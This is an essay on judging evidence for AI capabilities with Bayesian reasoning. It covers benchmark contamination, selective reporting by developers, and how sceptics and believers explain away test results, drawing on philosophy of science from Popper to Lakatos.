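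A sealed test by an independent laboratory would be much better evidence. The laboratory's lawyers would write new contracts with known mistakes and keep them secret until the test. The model would get one try, and the laboratory would publish the result either way. If a model with the ability would pass 80% of the time, and a model without it 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 16.

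| Evidence | Chance if the model has the ability | Chance if it doesn't | Credence if the evidence appears | Credence if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer announces success | 90% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| The model passes a sealed, independent test | 80% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.05 |

A pass on the sealed test is far stronger evidence of capability than a developer's announcement of success, because an incapable model would so rarely pass. This is true even though a capable model is less likely to pass the test than its developer is to announce success. Seven independent announcements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would count for slightly more than one pass, since 1.5⁷ is about 17. But announcements are seldom independent, because whatever made the developer too generous about the first result probably affected the rest.

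### When no announcement comes

A person who discounts announcements has to take silence more seriously. In the example, the chance of no announcement is 10% if the model has the ability and 40% if it doesn't. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/4 and lowers the person's credence from 0.20 to 0.06. A sceptic who says "they would have announced that anyway" should also count it as evidence against the ability when a developer that publicises all its other successes says nothing about contracts.

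The 6% assumes that the developer has had time to try the model and would want people to know if it worked. But companies sometimes keep quiet about abilities such as breaking into computers. If secrecy lowered the chance of announcing a real ability to 60%, the same as the chance of announcing a false one, then silence and an announcement would both have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the person should ignore either.

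### Test items in the training data

Sealing the test matters because a model that has seen the answers may pass without having the ability, which researchers call contamination. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the contracts and their mistakes leaked into the training data, and suppose that any model trained on them would pass. The chance of a pass rises to 90% for a capable model and to about 53% for an incapable one. A pass would now raise the person's credence only to 0.30, which makes it only slightly stronger evidence than a bare announcement.

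SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI coding, ran into this problem. OpenAI built it in 2024 from 500 real bugs in 12 public Python projects. The model receives the code as it was before the bug was fixed, along with a description of the bug, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same, giving its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

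OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software it was repairing. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only its ID.

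Other faults in the benchmark made models look worse than they were. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the hidden tests required a detail missing from the task description, such as a function name, so repairs that worked were marked as failures.

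Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, or less if the other 362 tasks contain flaws too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so further gains would have depended increasingly on memory. People surveyed at the start of 2025 had a median forecast of 88% for the end of that year, which may have been too high partly because the benchmark was more flawed than they knew. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

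The older scores have some value despite these problems. OpenAI still thinks the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress when it was new, and leaks and bad tests can more easily explain a gain of a few points near the top than a large rise.

### Many attempts and a few reports

Developers decide which results to publish, so the public sees filtered evidence. Filtering does little harm when everyone knows how many tests took place. If people know that a developer ran the sealed contract test exactly once and would certainly publish a pass, they can treat silence as a failure.

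Selective reporting does much more harm when the number of tests is unknown. Suppose the developer secretly ran 20 different sealed tests and published one pass. A model without the ability has a 5% chance of passing each test, so if the tests' errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one. A reader who knew about the 20 tests but heard only that the model had passed at least one should put the probability that it has the ability at 0.28. If the developer had published all the results, the reader could have been almost certain whether the model had the ability, because a capable model would pass about 16 of the tests and an incapable one about one.

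In August 2026 OpenAI published AI solutions to ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A Mastodon user called theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on gossip that OpenAI had tried about 500. That is hearsay, but it shows why the number of failures matters. If OpenAI did try 500 problems at $2,000 each, it spent $1 million, or $100,000 for each solution.

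The number of failures matters more to some claims than to others. Ten valid proofs show that AI can sometimes solve old problems, whether it tried ten or 500. But a reader who concluded from them that it would probably solve the next one would be badly wrong if it had tried 500 and failed on 490.

### Marcus's complaint about the October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 more open problems, produced by an unreleased model. The next day, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. Nobody outside the company knew how OpenAI had trained the model, or whether it had written each proof in one go or repeatedly revised it with the help of the proof-checking language Lean. Marcus concluded that the system might be a real step towards artificial general intelligence, or might only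 be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data, with no ability outside mathematics.

The complaint about the failure rate was too strong. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the release, said the company was publishing the number of problems attempted, along with estimates of computing cost and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the number as about 4,000. The 372 problems are therefore about 9% of those attempted, whereas OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions cover about 6% of the problems attempted.

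Marcus had a stronger case about procedure. A week earlier, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that OpenAI consulted, had set out a standard for such releases. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks a company to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. It also asks the company to report how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave the prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results.

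These gaps hardly affect the claim that the model can solve open problems, because readers can check the proofs, but they matter a great deal to what the release implies about other kinds of work. Readers can't tell from the results whether the model is improving at everything or only at work that a computer can mark, as Marcus said. Details of its training might help them tell which.

### Human help and lenient grading

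People can still help a model when the questions are kept secret. In early 2026, 11 mathematicians put together First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems that they had never published, so no model could have seen the answers. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, after hearing from experts, believed at least five of its models' proofs were correct. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had provided limited supervision and had sometimes suggested that the models retry a strategy.

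Because OpenAI disclosed this, a reader can adjust the claim to "can solve some research problems with occasional prompting from experts". Undisclosed help would mislead them. After AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quoted the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as unable to confirm how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had been involved or whether anyone could reproduce the results. That was a good reason for caution in 2025, but it is a weaker one now that AI has solved problems far harder than any Olympiad question, since a system that can do that probably needed no secret help with school mathematics.

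A developer can also be too generous when it grades its own model. Proofs written in ordinary language need a judge, and a lenient judge will pass some incapable models. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* notes that xAI graded its own model on the USAMO, an American math olympiad, without much transparency. Epoch AI adds that this practice is common and makes models hard to compare.

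### Sources that gain from belief

A company that sells AI gains when people believe in it, and this incentive can affect independent tests as well as the company's own announcements. One example is FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems that Todd and others tried to forecast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it is a reason to allow more for possible leaks when judging OpenAI's scores.

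Praise from a critic is usually better evidence. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration against the way AI companies were treating their subject. The signatories begin by granting that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, according to the text reproduced in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Suppose there was a 50% chance that such people would grant this if it was true, and a 2% chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio would be 25, which raises a probability of 0.20 to 0.86. The true ratio may be lower, because people who object to what AI is doing to mathematics have some motive to describe it as powerful. It would be higher if the admission came from someone who had publicly denied that AI could do such things.

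### Why a failure may be weak evidence

Reports of failure go through filters too. People share a chatbot's absurd answers and don't share the sensible ones. If a model answers some question correctly 99.9% of the time and a million people ask it, about 1,000 will get a wrong answer they could post. A screenshot of one wrong answer is therefore almost as likely to circulate if the model is excellent as if it is mediocre, so it should hardly affect anyone's view of the model. Similarly, someone who builds a test from questions that today's models get wrong will report low scores however good those models are.

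Poor prompting also makes a failure weaker evidence. In the contract example, failing the sealed test lowers the person's credence to 0.05. Suppose instead that the prompt was so vague that even a capable model would pass only 30% of the time, while an incapable one would still pass 5% of the time. A failure would lower the person's credence only to 0.16. A pass would still raise it to 0.60, because a vague prompt makes it no easier for an incapable model to succeed.

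An accurate report of an AI failure can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI tried the ten First Proof problems on a model that was still in training. At first the model could solve two of them. It later solved at least three more by OpenAI's estimate, two of them within two days of each other.

A model's failure on a coding test can be hard to interpret because the task itself may be broken. SWE-Bench Pro, the test OpenAI recommended when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified, has 731 public tasks, and in eight months the best models went from passing 23.3% of them to passing 80.3%. A sceptic could still have pointed to the 144 tasks (19.7%) that a model at the higher figure failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of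 these to be broken, while a panel of software engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249.

If about 220 tasks are broken, all 144 of the model's failures could be on broken tasks. But some of its successes are also in doubt, because even if it passed every sound task, at least 10 points of its 80.3% must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and so accept incomplete repairs. The engineers gave this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents put it at 4.1%. So a reader can't correct for the flaws simply by adding points to the model's score.

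OpenAI sells coding models and gains when people blame the tests for its models' failures. The engineers also saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have made them more likely to find fault. But OpenAI reported errors that made its models look better as well as errors that made them look worse, and it had to retract its own recommendation of the benchmark. Its explanation is probably right for many of the failures. To find out which ones, someone would have to repair the broken tasks and run the models again.

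### What an independent or mechanical check settles

When an AI solves a truly open problem, checking the proof in Lean removes most of these doubts. The solution can't have been in the training data, and lenient grading, enthusiasm or repeated guessing can't make an invalid proof pass the check.

Translating a problem into Lean still needs human judgement. In announcing a set of 68 problems for AI to solve in Lean, Epoch AI explains that a proof that passes is sound as long as the problem was translated correctly. A mistranslation could result in a correct proof of a different statement. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18. It warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain.

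Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements translated into Lean matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics. The risk of a bad translation varies between results. For example, the Lean statement of a theorem about the Riemann zeta function is nine lines long and uses the definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, so an error would be fairly easy to spot.

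A certificate also doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof. The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how well computers can approximate answers to hard optimization problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, and found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. Mathematicians will need months to work out whether the proofs contain important new ideas or mostly recombine old ones.

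A certificate also doesn't show what it took to produce the proof. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single AI agent, working from a single prompt, produced almost every one of the 372 results. Its earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Lean would accept a correct proof produced either way, or one produced with experts steering the model at every turn. To check OpenAI's account, outsiders would have to run the model themselves, and they couldn't while OpenAI kept it private.

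Most work that people want from AI, including reading contracts, has nothing like Lean to check it. The best substitute is a sealed test run by someone with no stake in the result. Even if the model passes, the person in the example still sees a one in five chance that it lacks the ability. If another laboratory wrote its own contracts for a second test, and its errors were independent of the first laboratory's, another pass would raise the person's probability that the model has the ability from 0.80 to 0.98.

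## How a sceptical view can survive every result

If a system has some ability, a sceptic who accepts the results of sealed, independent tests will soon come to believe in it. Yet some people go on doubting AI whatever the results. They may have started with a credence at or near zero, they may blame each success on a fault in the test, or they may doubt something that would make no difference to any test. Each of these ways of staying sceptical has drawbacks, which also apply to a confident believer who explains away every failure.

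### Theories that rule nothing out

In *Science* (1957), a lecture on how science differs from pseudoscience, the philosopher Karl Popper recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. The case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, but Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". (Popper answered that this case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.)

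Popper couldn't think of any human behaviour that Adler's theory would fail to explain. The theory gives the same explanation for a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child. Both feel inferior, and each needs to prove that he dares to do what he did. Adler's admirers saw this as the theory's great strength, but Popper came to see it as a weakness. If the theory doesn't make either act more probable, neither act is evidence for it, even though the theory explains both. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, would have failed if starlight had passed the Sun without bending. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. He added that its supporters must agree beforehand which observations would do so.

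A view can also start out testable and gradually stop being so. The philosopher Antony Flew illustrates this with a story in *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971). Two explorers find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds, and one of them decides that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch, but nobody comes. In case the gardener is invisible, they put up an electric fence and patrol it with bloodhounds. Nothing touches the fence, and the dogs never bark. The believer still insists that there is a gardener, but one whom nobody can see, touch, smell or hear. The other explorer asks how this gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew wanted to know what would have to happen for a believer in God to admit to being wrong. The same question applies to someone who thinks that AI can't reason, and to someone who thinks that it can.

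Nobody can test a theory on its own. *How to never be wrong* (2018), a review by the psychologist Samuel Gershman, traces this point to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who observed that an experiment tests a whole group of hypotheses at once. When a prediction fails, at least one of them is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all our beliefs, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis.

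A sceptic who predicts that a system will fail a test because it can't reason also relies on auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions a theory needs to yield a testable prediction. Here the sceptic assumes that the answers weren't in the training data, that the test requires reasoning, and that nobody helped the system. If the system passes, the sceptic can conclude only that it can reason or that at least one of these assumptions is false.

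In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagines a physicist who explains away every result that seems to count against Newton's theory. The physicist uses the theory to predict the path of a new planet, and the planet strays from it. He suggests that another planet, too small to see, is pulling it off course. Astronomers spend three years building a bigger telescope and find nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the second planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. A second satellite finds no magnetic field, and still nobody gives up Newton's theory. Lakatos concludes that even the most admired theories may not, on their own, forbid any observable event.

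So a sceptic who blames the test is doing something that good scientists also do. Whether it is reasonable depends on the numbers.

### Starting at or near zero

No evidence can change a credence of exactly 0 or 1, so someone who gives a capability claim a credence of 0 will never believe it, whatever AI does. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against holding such credences about anything except logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken.

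Few people who say a claim has zero probability can mean it literally, because anyone whose credence is exactly 0 should accept a bet that wins them a penny if the claim is false and costs them everything they own if it is true.

Unlike a credence of zero, a tiny credence can rise with evidence. If a sceptic gives a claim one chance in a million and then sees ten independent results, each four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, the sceptic's credence should rise to about one half.

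| Results so far | Credence in the claim |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 6% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 12 | 94% |

After five results, the sceptic still gives the claim a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, and a bystander could easily mistake them for someone who will never change their mind. Five more results bring them to about even odds. Starting at one in a billion would have delayed that point by only five results, and starting at one in a trillion by ten.

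A tiny credence leads to a run of bad predictions. If a capable system would pass each test 80% of the time and an incapable one 20% of the time, this sceptic starts out 80% confident of a failure and is wrong ten times in a row. At the outset they would have given ten straight passes a probability of about 1 in 5 million, while someone who began at even odds would have given them about 1 in 20.

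These figures depend on the results being independent. The philosopher David Hume argued that testimony could never establish a miracle, because the evidence for the laws of nature would always outweigh it. Gershman notes that several later philosophers replied that enough witnesses can provide strong evidence even if none of them is very reliable. But this reply fails if the witnesses all heard the story from the same person. Similarly, our sceptic might think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all the tests share a flaw that lets an incapable system pass as often as a capable one. Their credence in the claim can then never rise above about one in a thousand, however many tests the system passes. A tiny initial credence would not sustain their doubt for long by itself, but it can do so indefinitely when combined with a slight suspicion that all the tests share a flaw.

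### Dividing the blame between the system and the test

The philosophers Jon Dorling and Michael Strevens both used probability theory to work out how much a failed prediction should count against each hypothesis behind it. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that AI cannot design a clinical trial and, independently, 70% sure that a certain test of this ability is sound. A system that takes the test has a 1% chance of passing if the sceptic is right about both and a 50% chance otherwise, and it passes.

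| Possibility | Credence before | Chance of a pass | Credence after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability absent, test sound | 0.56 | 1% | 0.025 |
| Ability absent, test flawed | 0.24 | 50% | 0.532 |
| Ability present, test sound | 0.14 | 50% | 0.310 |
| Ability present, test flawed | 0.06 | 50% | 0.133 |

The sceptic's credence that the ability is absent falls from 80% to 56%. Their credence that the test is sound falls further, from 70% to 34%, because they were less confident in the test to begin with. Gershman stresses that this needn't involve wishful thinking, since it follows from Bayes's rule and the sceptic's starting credences.

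Strevens has a simpler formula for cases in which the result only rules out one combination and leaves the others in their old proportions. If h is the claim that the ability is absent, a the claim that the test is sound, and d the pass, then

P(h given d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a given h)] / [1 − P(a given h) × P(h)].

Under the same rule, someone who is 90% sure that the ability is absent and 50% sure of the test falls only to 82% after a pass, while someone who is 50% sure that it is absent and 90% sure of the test falls to 9%. The formula fails if the result bears on h in any other way. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a paper that compares the two approaches, favours Dorling's.

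### A new excuse each time, or one excuse for everything

After a single pass, the sceptic in the example thinks the ability is slightly more likely to be absent than present, which seems fair. The effect of more passes depends on whether the tests could all have the same flaw.

If different people write each test, and each test has an independent 30% chance of being flawed, the sceptic needs a separate flaw to explain each pass. The probability of passing each test is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157 for a system without the ability and 0.5 for a system with it. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds that the ability is absent by 0.314. After three passes, the sceptic's credence that it is absent falls to 11%, because the chance that all three tests were flawed is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

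If there is instead a 30% chance that one flaw affects every test, the sceptic needs only one excuse.

| Passes | Credence in absence if each test has its own flaws | Credence in absence if all tests share any flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 11% | 55% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 55% |

With a shared excuse, the sceptic's credence stalls near 55%. By the second pass they have all but ruled out the possibility that the ability is absent and the tests are sound. The possibilities that remain all make further passes equally likely, so further passes tell them nothing. (Strevens's formula gives the same 55% directly.)

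A sceptic can therefore watch a system pass a thousand tests and coherently still think it probably lacks the ability, but they can't still be 80% confident. Anyone who says they are as sure as before has broken the rule, even if they have a good excuse.

A sceptic who excuses a pass on grounds that also apply to later tests learns less from failures too. If the system had failed the first test, the sceptic's credence that it lacked the ability would have risen from 80% to 87%. After one excused pass, a failure on the next test raises that credence only from 56% to 57%, because the sceptic no longer trusts the tests much.

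The excuse must also explain the passes just as well as the ability would. Leaked answers, for example, might explain why a system passed an old exam, but they are a poor explanation for success on questions written last week. Suppose an incapable system would pass flawed tests only 20% of the time, instead of 50%. Even if one flaw affects every test, three passes would lower the sceptic's confidence that the system is incapable to 35%, then 16%, then 7%.

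Gershman describes campaigns that deliberately spread a shared excuse by undermining trust in the whole "measurement device". The tobacco industry did this to research on smoking, so it didn't have to find a fault in each study. General distrust of AI companies works similarly, because it applies to everything they announce. This distrust has some basis, since test leaks and selective reporting can distort results, but someone who relies on it should be able to say which results it doesn't apply to.

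Experiments on stereotypes suggest that people use one excuse to dismiss many counterexamples without noticing that they do so. Weber and Crocker found in 1983 that people revised a stereotype more when the traits that contradicted it were spread across many individuals than when a few individuals had them all. Gershman explains this by proposing that people treat those few as a special group and learn nothing from them about the rest. If people think about AI in the same way, hundreds of new theorems may change a sceptic's mind less than a handful of successes in each of a dozen fields, because the sceptic can dismiss every theorem by saying that mathematics is a special case. That may well be true, since a computer can check proofs.

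The same arithmetic applies to believers. Someone might start out 80% sure that AI can run a company's payroll and 70% sure that a trial was fair. The chances are now reversed, so a capable system has a 1% chance of failing a fair trial. If three trials at separate firms fail and each failure needs its own excuse, this person's confidence that AI can do the job should fall to 11%. If they can blame all three failures on customers who don't know how to use AI, it need only fall to 55%, but successes at such firms then hardly count in AI's favour.

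### Testing the excuse

When the same excuse would explain away any further results, testing the excuse is more informative than collecting more results. After one pass, the sceptic in the example is 56% confident in the sceptical view. Another pass would change that by about one percentage point, whereas learning that the test was sound would lower it to 7%, and learning that the test was flawed would return it to 80%.

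In the 1920s the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson ran similar experiments on the particles that atoms emit under bombardment. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen that Rutherford's assistants didn't see. Gershman recounts how Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick settled the matter by showing that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at the same rate even when there could have been no particles. A sceptic could check an AI test in a similar way, by giving it to a model that everyone agrees lacks the ability being tested. If that model passes about half the time, the sceptic was right about the test. If it nearly always fails, the sceptic needs a better objection.

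Chadwick's check showed that a doubt about the observers was right, but a doubt about the instrument can turn out to be wrong. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his critics questioned the telescope. This was reasonable in 1610, because the telescope was unfamiliar and many other telescopes weren't good enough to show what he had seen. Better evidence later proved him right.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, points out that scientists choose which theory an experiment tests. If readings from a radio telescope contradict a theory of gravity, scientists could instead treat them as refuting the theory of how radio telescopes work. OpenAI made this kind of choice when it responded to its model's surprising successes on SWE-bench Verified by investigating the test.

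The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that Bayesian calculations don't settle which hypothesis to blame when a prediction fails, and that scientists settle it by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. A Bayesian can accept that scientists do this. The calculation shows how far the sceptic's credences should move, but they will stay at 55% until somebody examines the tests.

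Lakatos thought that scientists can be justified in protecting a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he held that a research programme has a hard core of central claims, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to surprising new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments lead to no new predictions, or if the new predictions keep failing.

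The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice defended Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet. When Uranus strayed from the orbit the theory predicted, he and John Couch Adams independently proposed one, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, Le Verrier proposed another, which he called Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit without it. Nobody could have known from the form of the explanation that it would succeed for Uranus and fail for Mercury, but both times astronomers could test it by looking for the planet.

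A sceptic's excuse for an AI's success can also lead to a new prediction. A sceptic who says that a model passed a test because the answers had leaked should expect the model to do much worse on new questions. If it does, the sceptic has predicted something that the model's admirers didn't expect. If it does just as well, and the sceptic produces another excuse that predicts nothing, their view is degenerating.

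Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme, because it can recover, as AI research did. Bender recounts how funders cut back AI research in the United States after a 1966 report and in Britain after a 1973 report, both of which described great enthusiasm and disappointing results. The researchers who carried on had a lot of failure to explain away, and many of their critics must have thought them unreasonable.

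### Claims that make no difference to performance

Some sceptics accept every success and deny only that the system really understands what it is doing. If they think a system without understanding would succeed at every task just as often as a system with it, every result has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so no success can refute their view.

But no failure can support this sceptical view either. When a chatbot gets a simple sum wrong, sceptics who hold the view can't offer this as evidence that it doesn't understand arithmetic, since they think a chatbot that did understand would have been just as likely to get it wrong. They also can't use the view to predict what AI will do. Someone who argues that AI will never replace lawyers because it doesn't understand the law is also claiming that a lawyer's work requires understanding, and that claim would be refuted if AI did the work.

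Bender holds a similar but not identical view, that language models only manipulate linguistic form. She suggests that when a model seems to reason through a benchmark, its testers may be mistaking likely next words for reasoning. Her main precedent is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules, such as answering "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

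ELIZA shows that a program can seem to understand people when it doesn't, which makes fluent conversation weak evidence of understanding. ELIZA has less bearing on successes that don't depend on anyone's impression, such as a proof that a computer has checked.

Bender's view is open to evidence about how AI models work, even if no score would change her mind. She calls for severe testing of AI systems and argues that claims about their capabilities will remain unsupported without a theory of how the systems produce their outputs. Researchers could look for such a theory by tracing what happens inside a model, and might find that it represents more than patterns of words.

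She also cites a survey of documented AI failures by Raji and colleagues. These failures are good evidence that AI systems are often unreliable. If models that only manipulate form would fail more often than models that understand, the failures are also evidence that language models only manipulate form. But then the models' successes are evidence against that view.

Flew thought that a statement compatible with everything that could happen asserts nothing. The philosopher R. M. Hare replied with the story of a lunatic who believes that all dons, the teachers at Oxford, want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the kindest dons they can find, and he attributes their kindness to cunning. By Flew's test he isn't asserting anything, yet he differs from other people, and a don would have reason to feel uneasy near him. Two people could likewise predict the same behaviour from a chatbot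 and still treat it very differently, because only one of them believes that it understands.

Popper denied that falsifiability has anything to do with whether a claim is meaningful or true. He thought an untestable theory could be important, but that its supporters couldn't claim that observation supports it. This seems the fairest verdict on the claim that AI lacks real understanding, when the person making it lets nothing count against it. It applies equally to someone who insists that AI does understand and dismisses every blunder as a lapse.

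### Reasonable people who move apart

Two people can see the same results, and one can remain doubtful, without either having reasoned badly. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies to read. One found that the death penalty deters crime, and the other found that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in what they already believed.

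Many psychologists took this as a sign of irrationality. Gershman reports that Jern, Chang and Kemp showed in 2014 how perfectly rational people could do the same. Someone who suspects researchers of bias can treat a study they disagree with as further evidence of bias, and so become surer of their own view. The earlier theorem that shared evidence should be expected to bring people's views together doesn't apply here, because it assumes that they agree on how reliable the evidence is.

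For example, two investors are each 50% confident that a start-up's AI can draft patents. The company then releases a glossy promotional video. The first investor thinks a company with a working product has a 60% chance of making such a video, and a company without one only a 20% chance. The second investor reverses these figures, believing that companies with a working product are too busy selling it to make videos. After the video, the first investor's confidence rises to 75% and the second's falls to 25%.

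Both investors have followed Bayes's rule, but the second is in an awkward position, because they would have had to raise their credence to 0.67 if the company had made no video.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust in this way. Gershman describes an experiment in which participants chose between two mines and found either gold or rocks. The experimenters told some participants that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace the mine's contents with gold, and others that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks. Participants learned more from finding rocks when they knew about the tycoon, since the rocks could only have come from the mine itself. Similarly, a reader who thinks that AI companies fake some of their successes will reasonably learn more from failures than from successes.

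The philosopher Thomas Kelly has pointed out that people can also diverge because they look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike, and so find more real ones. Given everything they then know, it may be reasonable to discount that evidence. But someone who realizes they search this way should suspect that the evidence they liked has flaws they never looked for.

None of this settles how long a person may go on doubting. The philosopher Basil Mitchell, who also replied to Flew, describes a resistance fighter in an occupied country who meets a stranger claiming to lead the resistance and is deeply impressed by him. Afterwards the fighter sometimes sees the stranger helping the resistance and sometimes handing its members over to the enemy. Unlike Hare's lunatic, the fighter admits that the betrayals count against his belief in the stranger. Mitchell thinks nobody can say in advance when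 the fighter's trust would become silly, because this depends partly on how strong the first impression was.

Mitchell's fighter allows nothing to count decisively against the stranger's loyalty. For a Bayesian, enough betrayals should still outweigh the first impression, even if no single one does, unless the fighter's credence is exactly 1. Suppose that first night justified odds of 100 to 1 that the stranger was loyal, and each betrayal is half as probable if he is loyal as if he isn't. After seven betrayals with no help in between, the fighter should think him more likely a traitor than not.

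People who hold out against the evidence are sometimes right. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and for nearly three centuries nobody could detect this shift. His followers had to suppose that it was too small to see. Astronomers detected it in 1838, once telescopes were good enough.

An idea that nobody can test may still contain some truth. Popper's example is astrology, whose critics objected to the claim that heavenly bodies influence events on Earth. Galileo rejected the correct theory that the Moon causes the tides, probably because it sounded like astrology.

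## Changing the test after a machine has passed it

A sceptic whose prediction fails can blame an auxiliary hypothesis, such as the assumption that nobody leaked the answers. The sceptic can also accept the result, deny that the task ever needed the ability being tested, and propose a harder task. Opponents call this moving the goalposts. Sceptics can do this to avoid ever admitting error, but it can also be sensible if they have learned that the test was bad.

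### From Turing's list to the AI effect

Alan Turing described the habit in 1950, when very few computers existed. In the paper that proposed the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass as human in a typed conversation, he listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. Turing thought people had reached these conclusions by induction from the many machines they had seen, all built for narrow purposes. He added that explaining how a machine could do one of these things would not impress people much, because they would think any mechanical method "rather base".

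Sceptics who seem to have changed a test after a machine passed it are sometimes applying an older standard. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) notes that ChatGPT can write a sonnet on demand, a task from Turing's paper, but argues that something is still missing. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quoted, had already asked for more than a sonnet in 1949, demanding that the machine write it because of thoughts and emotions it had felt.

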